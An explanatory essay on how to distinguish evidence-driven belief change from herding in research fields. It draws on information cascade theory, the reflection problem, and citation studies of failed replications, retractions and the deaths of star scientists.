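# How to Tell Evidence-Driven Updating from Herding in Research Fields

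## What updating and herding each predict

Many researchers in a field may leave one line of work for another within a few years, and the shift is usually easier to see than its cause. Anyone who funds the field, enters it or relies on its conclusions has reason to ask whether the researchers found something out or followed one another. Economists, sociologists and philosophers of science have studied such shifts under names like social learning, conformity and herd behaviour, and their work bears on this question. The question also arises for AI alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, where several groups have changed topics within a short time.

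Evidence-driven updating means researchers change what they believe or work on because of results or arguments they have assessed themselves. Herding means they change what they work on because others have, and give their own evidence little or no weight. Economists often use "herd" more loosely. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of thirty years of theory, defines a herd as any case in which everybody behaves alike from some point on. By that definition, a field would count as a herd even if its members had each checked the same refutation of a method before giving the method up. The narrower sense, which implies copying, is the one that matters for judging evidence.

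Neither definition depends on whether the researchers behave sensibly. A graduate student who drops a method because a better-informed colleague has dropped it may be making her best choice, even though she hasn't looked at the evidence. This rational deference still counts as herding, because her decision adds almost no information to her colleague's. If she reads the colleague's argument, checks it and finds it sound, she has updated, even though the colleague went first.

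Jobs and grants create a different intermediate case, in which a researcher may move to a topic with more funding while believing that the old one was better. Akerlof and Michaillat (2017), in *Beetles*, model a promotion system in which tenured scientists favour candidates who share their beliefs, and find that a science run this way may never converge on the true paradigm. Rewards can also discourage crowding. Science gives most of the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, and *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013) says this rule can draw people away from "fashionable but oversubscribed ideas", then examines how it can fail to do so. A researcher who follows incentives may therefore join the crowd or leave it, and either move is weak evidence about which topic is sound.

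Common shocks, such as a new result, a new model or a new grant programme, move many groups at once without any of them copying another. A common shock looks very like herding unless examined closely. If the shock is a result and the groups have studied it, they have updated, but all on the same piece of evidence. If it is a grant programme, they may have learned nothing about the topic.

The difference between updating and herding matters to outsiders who judge a method by how many researchers have abandoned it. A hundred researchers who have each tested a method and given it up provide a hundred pieces of evidence against it, but if ninety-seven of them copied the other three, the group provides little more evidence than those three alone. Philosophers dispute how much more. Alvin Goldman criticised the idea that a novice faced with disagreeing experts should side with the majority, and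 *When experts disagree* (2006) replies that his argument rests on a principle about non-independent opinions that does not hold in general. The reply has some force for research fields, because followers who choose their leader carefully, and who would have deserted a careless one, add evidence that the leader is reliable. That evidence is much weaker than a fresh test of the method.

### How sensible people reach a wrong consensus

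Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) give the standard account of rational copying in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. An information cascade is a run of choices in which each person rationally copies earlier ones, so that later choices reveal no new private evidence. In one of their examples, a referee who learns that another journal has rejected a manuscript has a reason to lean towards rejection. A referee at a third journal who learns of both rejections leans further that way, even though the first rejection may have strongly influenced the second.

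Their simplest model uses only coin tosses and Bayes' rule. Suppose researchers decide one after another whether to adopt a method that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has run a private test that gives the right answer two times in three. Each can see what all earlier researchers chose, but not their test results. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the researcher decides by tossing a coin.

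The first researcher has only her own test and follows it. The second can infer her result from her choice. If his own test agrees with hers, he chooses as she did. If it disagrees, the two tests cancel and he tosses the coin. If the first two choose differently, the third researcher knows that their tests cancelled, so she is in the same position as the first and the process starts again. If the first two chose alike, the third copies them whatever her own test shows.

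The arithmetic for a pair explains why:

- Both choose correctly with probability 2/3 × (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 5/9. The first test is right, and the second is either right too or wrong and rescued by the coin.
- Both choose wrongly with probability 1/3 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 2/9.
- They split with the remaining probability, 2/9.

When the first two researchers agree, the odds are thus 5 to 2, or 2.5 to 1, in favour of their choice. The third researcher's own test carries odds of only 2 to 1, so if it contradicts their choice, the combined odds still favour it by 2.5 ÷ 2 = 1.25 to 1. She is then right five times in nine if she copies them and four times in nine if she trusts her own test. Because she would copy them whatever her test showed, her choice gives later researchers no new evidence. The fourth researcher knows this, faces the same 2.5 to 1 odds, and copies as well, as does everyone after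 that.

Each pair has a 7/9 chance of starting a cascade, which includes a 2/9 chance of starting a wrong one. A split restarts the process on the same terms, so the probability of ending in a wrong cascade is (2/9) ÷ (7/9) = 2/7, or about 29%. The general formula in the 1992 paper gives the probability of a correct cascade as p(p + 1) ÷ [2(1 − p + p²)], where p is the accuracy of a test. This comes to 5/7 when p is 2/3. Cascades also start early: the first two people start one in 78% of sequences, and fewer than one sequence in 1,800 has no cascade after ten people.

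If eleven researchers share their test results and go with the majority, they err only when six or more tests are wrong. Adding the probabilities of six through eleven wrong tests gives (14,784 + 5,280 + 1,320 + 220 + 22 + 1) ÷ 3¹¹, which is 21,627 ÷ 177,147, or about 12%. Eleven people who share their results therefore do much better than a thousand who can see only one another's choices. The thousand barely improve on a researcher working alone, who errs 33% of the time.

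With the same numbers, if the first two researchers adopt the method and ninety-eight others follow them, the odds that it is good are still 2.5 to 1. A hundred independent tests that all favoured it would give odds of 2¹⁰⁰ to 1.

A respected leader can make a field less accurate. If everyone knows that the first researcher's test is very slightly more accurate than the rest, the second researcher defers to it when their tests conflict, instead of tossing a coin, and so does everyone later. The whole field then relies on a single test, and the field's error rate goes back up to about one in three. Bikhchandani and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to explain a social change should pay close attention to the early leaders, and that looking for grand causes can be futile when chance early events set off mass behaviour.

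### Why cascades should break easily, and why they often do not

A little public evidence should be enough to break a cascade, because every member is close to indifferent and can work out that the consensus rests on about two tests. In the example, suppose someone publishes a test that goes against the method. A researcher whose private test is also unfavourable will then reject the method, as long as the published test's accuracy exceeds 5/9, or about 56%. After that, choices depend on private tests again and so carry information. This holds whether three people or three thousand had already adopted the method. By contrast, conformity from the other usual sources, such as punishment of deviants, a shared standard that benefits everyone who uses it, or simply liking company, becomes harder to break as more people join.

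Regular public evidence also makes the crowd more likely to settle on the right answer. With private tests that are right three times in four, Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that a long sequence of decisions ends in the correct cascade 81% of the time if nobody publishes anything. An average of one public release per thousand decisions raises that to 86%, and ten raise it to 98%. On this account, a field that publishes its negative results should spend less time holding a wrong view than one that leaves them unpublished. But a noisy public result that arrives before anyone has decided can start a fad, because everyone then acts on it and their decisions never reveal their private test results. The 1992 paper mentions early reports about oat bran and cholesterol.

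In laboratory experiments, cascades usually form when this theory predicts, but they break less often than it predicts. In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) paid people to guess in turn which of two urns an experimenter was drawing from. Each person saw one private draw and all the earlier guesses. Rational cascades formed in most of the rounds where they were possible. *Fragility of information cascades* tested whether cascades break by adding better-informed participants. According to the theory, these participants should have overturned a cascade whenever their private information contradicted it, but only one-third of the cascades broke in this way. The less-informed participants also became more inclined to follow as identical guesses accumulated, although in the theory those later guesses carry no information.

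By contrast, Georg Weizsäcker's 2010 analysis of many such experiments found that participants follow their own information more often than is best for them, according to the literature review in *Learning Through Imitation* (2026). Both findings can be true, because people may be slow to join a crowd but then give its size too much weight. The 29% figure describes ideal reasoners in a stylised queue, so it can't be used as an estimate for any real field. The mechanism still applies to real fields, where herds may persist despite evidence that should break them up.

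### When everyone agrees but nobody has stopped looking

In the simple model, people all act alike and ignore their own evidence at the same time, but newer theory shows that either can happen without the other. The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues describes both cases. If a topic becomes less rewarding as more people work on it, someone may ignore their private evidence and still go against the crowd, simply because the topic is crowded. In what theorists call a limit cascade, everyone ends up acting alike, even though each person would still switch if they received a strong enough private signal. Such signals become ever less likely, so learning keeps slowing but never stops completely, and the group can stay wrong forever. The survey adds that an observer may be unable to distinguish very slow learning of the correct answer from learning that has stopped at a wrong one.

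Chen (2026), in *Herding with Multiple States*, allows the truth to take more than two values. Chen reserves "herding" for groups that fail to learn the right action. With two possible truths, a group's starting beliefs do not affect whether it herds in this sense, provided that it rules nothing out, but with three they can. In Chen's example, one action is right in states 1 and 3 and the other is right in state 2. A group that starts out rating states 1 and 3 exactly equal, and each less likely than state 2, can settle on the wrong action for good. From almost any other starting point outside the region where people already ignore their signals, it learns the right one. Beliefs at which everyone would copy exist whichever way the group starts, but it drifts towards them only from the first kind of starting point. Research questions usually have more than two possible answers (a method may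 fail outright, work only at small scale, or work but cost too much), so it is risky to infer that a cascade has happened just because one is possible. Chen also notes that agreement on an action need not be a cascade, since private signals may still lead people to choose differently and the group's beliefs may keep changing.

To tell which of these is happening, a researcher has to find out what people believe as well as what they do. *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory* (Çelen and Kariv, 2004) separated cascades from herd behaviour by having participants reveal their beliefs. Çelen and Kariv point out that this technique is available only in a laboratory. Outside the laboratory, the nearest substitute is what researchers write about their reasons.

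### The reflection problem

The economist Charles Manski (1993) showed in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* that even a perfect record of who left a topic and when may not reveal whether the members of a group influence one another. He called this the reflection problem. His later lecture, *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006), explains the name. Someone who sees a person and their mirror image move together, but knows nothing of optics, cannot tell whether the image moves the person, the person moves the image, or both respond to an outside stimulus (the common shock).

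A stripped-down version of the linear model in the working paper, Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, shows where the difficulty lies. Let m be the share of a group that leaves a topic and z the strength of the evidence that all its members face. Let γ stand for the direct pull of the evidence and β for the pull of other people's departures. Then

m = βm + γz, and therefore m = γz ÷ (1 − β).

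Suppose z is 1 and 40% of the group leaves. This fits γ = 0.4 and β = 0, which would mean everyone judged the evidence independently. It fits γ = 0.1 and β = 0.75 equally well, and then three-quarters of the movement is imitation. More data of the same kind will not distinguish the two cases, because such data determine only γ ÷ (1 − β).

An observer needs information beyond the behaviour itself. Manski found that inference is impossible without prior information about who belongs to whose reference group, and that even with it, much depends on how what defines the groups relates to what affects people directly. In a research field, an observer therefore has to know who pays attention to whom, then look for groups that watched the same leader but faced different evidence, or faced the same evidence without watching the leader. The 1991 paper lists three sources of evidence on social influence: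 experiments that assign people to groups at random, people's own statements of why they act as they do, and records of behaviour. Nobody assigns researchers to fields at random, so observers have to rely mostly on researchers' statements and on differences in the evidence each group faced.

### Four signatures

A signature is an observable feature of a shift that is more likely under updating than under herding, or the reverse. Four signatures are available for research fields.

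| Signature | Evidence-driven updating | Herding |
|---|---|---|
| Timing after negative results | Departures follow a published failure, and stronger results move more people | Departures follow a leader's move, with or without a new result before it |
| Public reasons | People who leave give specific reasons that vary with their own work | People leave silently or repeat the leader's reasons |
| Independence of groups | Groups with few ties reach similar decisions at similar times, some of them from their own tests | Groups trail a few leaders, and those with the closest ties move first |
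| Tags, citations and hiring | Citations gather on the negative result and on attempts to check it; hiring changes afterwards | Citations gather on the leader's announcement; counts and job adverts turn before any result explains the turn |

Both updating and herding predict that researchers will leave a field after a failed test, since in theory even a weak negative result can break a cascade. The number who leave, relative to the strength of the result, is therefore more informative than the order of events. If half a field leaves over one small study, the field probably had little evidence behind it. If hardly anyone leaves after a strong and widely read refutation, that counts against updating and resembles the laboratory cascades that well-informed participants did not break. Departures that coincide with grant deadlines fit the incentive explanation better than updating or herding.

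The reasons researchers give publicly come closest to the beliefs that experimenters can elicit in a laboratory. But people can find reasons after they have decided, and a follower can take them from the leader's essay. Details from a researcher's own work are hard to copy, such as a dataset on which the method failed, or a contrary result and an explanation of why it was outweighed. Publishing such details also changes the process under study. The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues shows that people eventually settle on the right action in the version of the model where everyone can see earlier tests as well as earlier choices.

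Independence has the clearest rationale of the four. If a choice reflects merit, groups that cannot see one another should make similar choices, whereas copying should lead separate groups to different choices, depending on who chose first. The survey cites an experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) on music downloads, in which people could see what earlier listeners had chosen. When the experimenters ran several such markets separately, the popularity rankings of the same songs had only a very low, though positive, correlation across markets. Research groups are seldom this isolated, and shared events also make their agreement harder to interpret. Ten laboratories that drop a method in the same month have probably not copied one another, but if they all read the same paper the month before, their decisions rest on a single result that each laboratory assessed. Their agreement is then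 stronger evidence than one laboratory's assessment of that result, but much weaker than ten separate results.

Trends in forum tags, citations and hiring are the easiest evidence to collect but the hardest to interpret, because they record group behaviour and are therefore subject to the reflection problem. Financial economists face the same problem when they measure how far fund managers trade the same shares in the same direction. These trends are most useful for dating a shift, so that one can check what came just before it. Hiring is harder to interpret because it is also partly a cause of the shift. A department that recruits for the new topic draws people in regardless of what they think of the evidence. If it prefers candidates who already agree with it, the bias that Akerlof and Michaillat describe can keep the topic going after its support has weakened.

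### Putting numbers on a signature

None of the signatures is proof, but the likelihood ratio measures how far each should move an observer's opinion. This ratio is how many times more probable the observation is under one explanation than under the other. The observer updates by multiplying the prior odds by the ratio.

The figures in this example are invented to show the method. If departures cluster in the months after a negative result in 60% of evidence-driven shifts and 20% of herding-driven shifts, seeing a cluster gives a likelihood ratio of 60 ÷ 20 = 3 in favour of updating. An observer who thought the two explanations equally likely would then move to odds of 3 to 1, or a 75% probability of updating. An observer who had given updating a 20% chance would move from odds of 1 to 4 to odds of 3 to 4, and would still think herding more likely, at 57%. If there is no cluster, the ratio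 is 40 ÷ 80, or one half, and the first observer's probability of updating would fall from 50% to 33%.

The ratios for the four signatures can be multiplied only if, within each explanation, knowing one signature doesn't help predict another. In research fields it usually does. If specific public reasons also had a ratio of 3, multiplying it by the ratio for timing would give 9 and bring the even-handed observer to 90%, but this would be correct only if the timing didn't help predict the reasons. Suppose one group publishes a negative result together with an essay on why it is leaving the topic. Everyone then measures the departures from the paper's date, others repeat the essay's reasons, and both attract citations, so a single event produces three of the signatures.

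The first ratio can be used as it stands, but the second should be calculated only among cases that already show a cluster of departures. It is the probability of finding specific reasons in those cases under updating, divided by the same probability under herding. If the reasons always appear with the cluster under both explanations, the second ratio is 1, so the combined ratio is still 3 and the observer should stay at 75%. The same discount applies when the observations are groups instead of signatures. Five laboratories that share staff, funders and a reading list count as fewer than five independent observations.

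## What researchers do after a failed replication or a retraction

The timing signature relies on researchers leaving a claim once a strong negative result is public. To use it, an observer needs a base rate for how far and how fast researchers usually move after such a result. Psychology and biomedicine have good measurements of this because failed replications and retractions have dates. A replication repeats an earlier study to see whether its result recurs, and a retraction formally withdraws a published paper. Most of the measurements count citations, which are only a rough guide to what researchers believe or work on.

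### Failed replications in psychology

Some of the strongest negative results in psychology come from projects in which many laboratories repeat one well-known experiment, following a plan they registered in advance. Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021), in *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, examined how the original studies were cited after four such failures, in which the new samples were 23 to 211 times as large as the originals. One failure concerned ego depletion, the idea that self-control runs down with use. The original experiment, from 1998, had 67 participants and found a difference of 2.05 standard deviations between groups, which is enormous for psychology. When 23 laboratories tested 2,141 people, the difference was 0.04. Another concerned facial feedback, the idea that a person's expression affects what they feel. The other two concerned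 claims that brief reminders of money or of the American flag shift people's attitudes.

Hardwicke and colleagues read 604 articles that cited the original studies before or after the replications, and judged whether each citation supported the claimed effect. Citations of the original facial-feedback paper fell from 56 in 2015, the year before the replication, to 41 in 2019, while citations of other articles from the same journal and year kept rising. The share of its citations that were favourable fell from 88% to 78%. Yearly citations of the 1998 ego-depletion paper rose from 191 to 199 over the same period, and the favourable share fell from 79% to 77%.

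Most articles that cited the two famous papers didn't mention the replications. Of the articles that cited the 1998 ego-depletion paper in 2019, only 18% also cited its failed replication. The replicators had adapted their computer task from a little-cited 2014 paper, and over 88% of the articles that cited that paper also cited the replication, probably because their authors knew that narrow literature well.

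Sixty articles cited an original study favourably even though they also cited its replication, and 31 of them gave a reason. All the articles that defended an original study made 58 arguments between them, and 45 of these were that the replication's methods differed or that the effect appears only under certain conditions. Only a minority of these articles had an original author or a known past collaborator as an author, so the defence did not depend on the original researchers and their circle. The defenders may still have borrowed their arguments from the original researchers, some of whom had publicly challenged the replications in 2016.

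Four hand-picked cases can't show how researchers respond on average. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (von Hippel, 2022) tracked citations of 98 articles from 2008 that a large project had tried to replicate, with results published in 2015. Compared with successful replications, failed ones reduced citations of the original by 5% to 9%, which was not significantly different from zero. Fewer than 3% of the articles citing the originals also cited the replication attempt. *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* (Schafmeister, 2021) studied 95 replications from the same project and also found little evidence that citations adjusted to the results.

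Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, studied 80 papers from three replication projects covering psychology, economics, and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. The papers that failed to replicate drew about 16 more citations a year than those that succeeded, and the gap did not change significantly after the failures became public. Only 12% of the later citations of failed papers acknowledged the failure. The follow-up was short, with only one full year for the *Nature* and *Science* papers. Even well-informed readers might have responded little, because those who already doubted a finding had little reason to change their minds when it failed. Experts had bet on which findings would hold up before the replications, and their bets predicted the results well.

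Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, found a clearer effect with a larger sample. They compared the citations that 228 papers received after failing to replicate with the number expected from the papers' ages and earlier trends. The papers averaged 20.8 citations a year instead of the expected 24.1, a 14% reduction, and the shortfall grew over time. The researchers estimate that detecting the initial drop reliably takes about 100 papers that failed to replicate, which helps explain why smaller studies were inconclusive. The first year or two will probably show only the start of a response, and anyone judging how AI researchers responded to the 2025 negative results on sparse autoencoders has only that short period to go on.

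The failed replications may have caused less than the full 14% drop in citations, because Clark and colleagues had no comparison group of papers that nobody had tried to replicate, and psychologists were losing confidence in small experiments generally during those years. Von Hippel's comparison with successful replications avoids much of this problem, but it is too imprecise to rule out either no effect or a 14% drop. However, both studies count critical citations along with favourable ones, so approval may have fallen further than total citations did.

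Recent work has not raised the estimate. In *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer (2025) studied critical comments published in the *American Economic Review* between 2010 and 2020. The comments were hardly cited and had no effect on citations of the original papers, even where they identified substantive problems. In a survey, the original authors and their critics often disagreed about whether the contribution still stood. In *Do Replications Influence the Impact of Original Claims?*, a preliminary analysis, Weinerova, Wallrich and Röseler (2026) added the missing comparison group by matching papers with failed replications to similar control papers. They used a library of more than 1,000 replications from several fields.

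### The candidate genes for depression

Ego depletion and facial feedback each began with a single famous experiment, whereas the search for depression genes was a whole research programme. Its best-known claim concerned the gene for the serotonin transporter, the protein that antidepressants such as Prozac act on. 5-HTTLPR, a stretch of DNA near this gene, comes in a short and a long version. In 2003 Avshalom Caspi and colleagues reported that people with the short version were more likely to become depressed after stressful events. Researchers called genes like this one "candidates" because they had picked them in advance, based on theories about the biology of depression.

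The literature grew quickly and stayed inconsistent. According to *The Genetics of Major Depression* (2014), a 2013 search for articles on genetic association and depression returned more than 1,500 results, and researchers had tested almost 200 genes. The review lists five pooled analyses of whether the length of 5-HTTLPR is itself associated with depression. Three found a statistically significant link and two did not, and none put the increase in the odds of depression above 20%. Pooled analyses of the claim about stress also disagreed. One large analysis found no link, and about a year later another team found one, as Discover magazine reported at the time. With results this mixed, a researcher could carry on in good faith, although *Citation bias and selective focus on positive findings in the literature* (2016) concluded that published discussion of the stress claim was more positive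 than the evidence warranted.

Much larger tests followed. Robert Culverhouse and colleagues persuaded the teams that had collected data on the stress claim to run identical analyses, covering more than 40,000 people. They found no evidence for the claim, according to WashU Medicine, the medical school where Culverhouse works. In *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses*, Border and colleagues (2019) tested all 18 genes that researchers had studied at least ten times for depression, using preregistered analyses and samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. They found no clear evidence that any of the commonly studied variants affected depression, either directly or in combination with stress and other environmental factors. As a set, the 18 genes were no more strongly associated with depression than genes chosen at random. CU Boulder's article *Do depression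 genes exist?* (2019) reports the team's conclusion that scientists should abandon candidate-gene hypotheses.

Some researchers continued to pursue candidate genes for depression after Border and colleagues' 2019 test failed to support them. *Association study of six candidate genes with major depressive disorder* (2021) found no association in a sample from Pakistan, yet recommended studying the same six genes in more detail. *Investigating the role of the relaxin-3/RXFP3 system in neuropsychiatric disorders* (2023), itself a candidate-gene study with disappointing results, cites Border and colleagues in support of a shift away from such studies. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression* (2026) still reviews candidate-gene studies, but warns that a single common variant is unlikely to have a large, reliable effect. These papers show that the approach survived for at least seven years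 after the test, but not how much of the field still used it.

The field's change of mind would be hard to date to 2019. Geneticists already had another method, the genome-wide association study, which scans the whole genome without choosing genes in advance. By early 2019 they had used it to link 102 variants to depression, each with a very small effect. Researchers who had already switched to this method learned little from Border and colleagues' refutation, and those who switched afterwards had both the refutation and a better method to move to. Counting only the researchers who switched from 2019 onwards would miss the earlier ones, and could credit the refutation with some switches that the new method caused.

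### Retractions and the papers around them

A retraction is easier to act on than a failed replication, because readers don't have to judge which of two studies to believe. Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014), in *Retractions*, found that retracted biomedical papers lost 69% of their citations relative to comparable papers. They were more interested in whether researchers would also avoid related papers that had not been retracted.

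Azoulay and colleagues found them using the "related articles" function of PubMed, the main database of biomedical research. The function measures how much two papers' subject keywords overlap. Professional indexers assign the keywords, so authors can't choose fashionable ones. The researchers kept only papers that had appeared before the retraction and shared no author with the retracted paper. As controls for each paper, they used the articles printed immediately before and after it in the same journal issue. The controls therefore had the same age and journal but usually a different topic.

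They then compared how citations of the two groups changed. Suppose a related paper drops from 10 citations a year to 8 after the retraction, while its controls drop from 10 to 8.5. Ageing explains the fall to 8.5, and the remaining loss is 0.5 ÷ 8.5, or about 6%. The average loss they found was also roughly 6%, across some 60,000 related papers and 110,000 controls. The two groups showed no sign of diverging before the retraction, but the gap between them widened over the following decade.

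The size of the loss depended on why the paper had gone:

| Reason for retraction | Citations lost by the retracted paper | Citations lost by related papers |
|---|---|---|
| Findings still valid, as with duplicate publication or most plagiarism | 38% | No detectable loss |
| Findings in doubt, for example because others could not replicate them | 66% | 8.7% |
| Findings void because of fraud or a fatal error | 73% | 6.2% |

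The difference between 8.7% and 6.2% is within statistical error, but the contrast with the first row is what one would expect if researchers pay attention to evidence. Attention to evidence would also explain why, where the findings were void, related papers that had cited the retracted one lost 14.8%, while papers it had cited gained 6.1%. Researchers seem to have moved away from work that depended on the bad result and back to the older work it was built on.

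Other results are harder to explain in this way. Among retracted papers whose findings were equally void, fraud led to a 7.8% drop in citations of related papers, but honest mistakes led to no drop on average. After a fraud, readers might reasonably suspect more fraud in related work, but Azoulay and colleagues also found that academics and company scientists responded differently. Both groups cut their citations of the retracted papers to the same extent, but academics also cut their citations of related papers by about 5%, while company scientists hardly cut theirs. Azoulay and colleagues think that academics partly feared for their reputations if they stayed in a tainted field, and that company scientists, who care more about whether a product will work, had less to fear.

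Company research is more applied, so company researchers may depend on different papers than academics do. To test this objection, Azoulay and colleagues separated the related papers that patents had cited from those they hadn't, and found that academics avoided only the papers without a patent citation. This narrows the finding to more basic research, which was over 90% of the sample. They say that their data can't measure how much of the decline came from learning and how much from concern for status. But if even part of it came from concern for status, researchers can leave a field right after a negative result for reasons that have little to do with what the result showed.

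Researchers can go too far in abandoning a line of work after a retraction, as some did after the South Korean stem-cell scandal. In 2005 Woo-Suk Hwang and colleagues claimed to have obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo, and *Science* retracted the paper within a year. Some researchers left the field, and the South Korean government reduced its funding for five years. In late 2007 a Harvard team showed that some of the paper's lesser claims contained useful insights into other ways of producing such cells. Researchers had been slow to look at these methods because they came from a retracted paper.

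After a retraction for void findings, the number of new papers in the surrounding field fell by about 27% relative to control fields, and funding from the US National Institutes of Health fell by about 74%. Some researchers may have left because they could no longer get grants. To an outsider, their leaving would look like a prompt response to evidence, although the evidence may have persuaded only the funders.

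### What a slow response can mean

A psychology paper's citations fall by perhaps a tenth after a failed replication, while a biomedical paper's fall by more than two-thirds after a retraction. Most negative results about a research method resemble failed replications, since no journal withdraws the method and its supporters can dispute the test. A slow response to such results is therefore normal and isn't by itself a sign that researchers are following the crowd.

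But inertia would produce the same pattern. A researcher who has cited a paper for ten years may keep citing it, without copying anyone, because she never heard that it failed to replicate. The very low share of articles that cite replications makes this plausible, and von Hippel recommends that search engines give replications more prominence. A randomised trial now under way should help to separate these explanations. It is part of *Making Replications Count*, a project run by FORRT, a network that promotes reproducible research, and it notifies preprint authors about replications of studies relevant to their work. If the notified authors change what they cite, many of those who weren't notified probably didn't know about the replications. If they don't, they may be unconvinced, or unwilling to break with colleagues who still accept the claim.

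Researchers may also keep citing a paper after they stop believing its findings, whether for its procedures, for the history of an idea, or because a reviewer expects it. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* presents 13 statements by psychologists about how they lost confidence in their own published findings, and a wider survey suggests that such doubts are common but rarely become public. Belief can change quickly when someone does speak up. In the experiments in *Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings*, readers' belief in a finding dropped sharply when its original authors conceded that new data had overturned it. That is a reasonable response, because authors have strong motives not to concede, but it also means that researchers may wait for the leaders of their field before visibly reacting to evidence they have already seen.

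Researchers' choice of new projects is probably a better measure than their citations. In Azoulay and colleagues' data, the number of new papers in the affected fields fell far more steeply than citations of older related papers. Social priming, the claim that subtle cues can change people's behaviour, may be a similar case in psychology. Clancy, in *Does Science Self-Correct?*, cites a report that research using social priming declined rapidly after widespread failures to replicate, but he calls the evidence anecdotal and found no peer-reviewed study of the decline. Even a real decline could have more than one cause. *Psychology, replication & beyond* (2016) argues that psychologists mostly abandon hypotheses because they lose interest, and rarely because of one decisive negative result.

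Because a visible exodus rarely follows a strong negative result, the timing signature is much more informative when it appears than when it doesn't. Suppose that an exodus occurs within three years in 15% of fields where researchers weigh the evidence themselves, and in 5% of fields where they follow one another. Both figures are invented, but the first is low to reflect psychology's low rate. An exodus would triple the odds in favour of updating, provided that grants and reputations didn't cause it. The absence of one would multiply those odds by 85 ÷ 95, or about 0.89, moving an observer from 50% to only 47%.

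## What happens to a field when its leading scientist dies

When a leading researcher dies, the published results stay the same. If the field then changes direction, the evidence alone can't have been keeping it on its old course. A failed replication, by contrast, changes the evidence on a topic while its leading researchers remain in the field.

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied the deaths of 452 leading life scientists. The title alludes to the physicist Max Planck's claim that new scientific truths win because their opponents eventually die.

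### How the comparison works

The researchers began with 12,935 elite scientists, about 5% of the relevant workforce. Scientists qualified if they ranked among the most cited, best funded or most prolific in patents, belonged to the US National Academy of Sciences or the National Academy of Medicine, or had won certain early- or mid-career awards. Of these scientists, 452 "stars" died between 1975 and 2003 while still publishing or holding grants. Their median age at death was 61.

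The researchers identified each star's subfields from the papers in the star's last five years that listed the star as last author, the usual place for the head of a laboratory. For each paper, they used PubMed's "related articles" function, as Azoulay's retraction study also did, to find the papers closest to it in subject. They counted each resulting set as one subfield. Ira Herskowitz, a biologist in San Francisco who died in 2003, was last author on 12 papers in his final five years and so had 12 subfields. One consists of the 72 papers closest to his 1998 article on how yeast forms spores. The function doesn't use citations or co-authorship, so a subfield can include people who never met the star.

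For comparison, the researchers looked in the same journal and year for papers with similar numbers of authors and citations, written by living stars of similar age. One match for the yeast paper was an article on hepatitis C. The matching produced 31,142 control subfields for the 3,076 that had lost a star. The two groups followed similar paths until the death, so a gap that opens afterwards is probably due to the star's death.

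### Newcomers arrive and collaborators fade

After a star scientist died, papers by their past co-authors fell by 20.7% relative to the controls, and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Both figures exclude the star's own papers. Co-authors had written about 11% of the papers, so their decline removed roughly 2% of the subfield's output, while the others added nearly 8%. The direct estimate for the whole subfield is a rise of 5.2%, which is too imprecise to rule out no change. The co-authors' decline and the others' increase both grew over the years after the death.

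Most of the extra papers came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, not from the star's established rivals. The number of papers by non-collaborators that reached the top 1% of all biomedical papers by citations rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom three-quarters hardly changed.

The newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions but brought in recent ideas from elsewhere. All the growth came from papers that cited nothing in the subfield, but Azoulay and colleagues found no sign that these papers radically disrupted earlier work. The newcomers' total output did not rise, so they seem to have written these papers instead of others in their old fields.

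### Why the newcomers had stayed away

Few stars were in a position to keep outsiders out by controlling funding or journals. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on National Institutes of Health grant-review panels, and only three were journal editors.

The star's eminence mattered more. Papers by non-collaborators rose by about 13% when the star's citation count was above the median, and by about 4%, which is not distinguishable from zero, when it was below. Azoulay and colleagues infer that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous figure. In Undark's *Do the Deaths of Top Scientists Make Way for New Growth?* (2019), the philosopher Kevin Zollman suggests the mundane reason that scientists have more ideas than time, and may pass over one that would take a lot of effort to get accepted.

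The star's circle may also have kept people out. Among the more eminent stars, entry was weaker in subfields where papers clustered tightly around one topic, cited one another heavily or came from a close-knit set of co-authors. None of these differences is statistically significant. Entry also looked weaker where more of the star's collaborators sat on grant panels. These comparisons are between different kinds of subfield, so they show only correlations. Perhaps eminent stars work on questions where outsiders have more to contribute.

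Nobody asked the newcomers why they came, and Azoulay told Undark that the researchers don't know whether the newcomers were turning against the star. The article raises the possibility that journal editors admitted new authors to fill the space left by the star's group. The rise was largest in subfields where the star's work had been losing momentum before the death. Outsiders may have seen for some time that the old approach was becoming less productive, and acted on that evidence only after the star died.

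On any of these readings, the newcomers had not been herding behind the star, since they had worked on something else. The study is better evidence of deterrence, which can make a field look more united than informed opinion is. Suppose a hundred researchers consider a topic, and the forty who doubt the leader's approach choose another field. A survey of the sixty who remain would find unanimous agreement and miss the doubters.

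### Copying a leader and depending on one

The collaborators published less on the topic after the star died, which makes them look more like followers. But they may have published less because they lost the ideas, money and students that a leader supplies. A researcher who can't do the work as well without a leader may still have chosen the topic after weighing the evidence herself, rather than because the leader picked it.

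An earlier study, *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008), suggests that scientists depend on their star collaborators. After 112 stars died suddenly, their collaborators' output, weighted by journal standing, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. The collaborators' output of papers written without the star also fell, so the loss of joint projects can't fully explain the decline.

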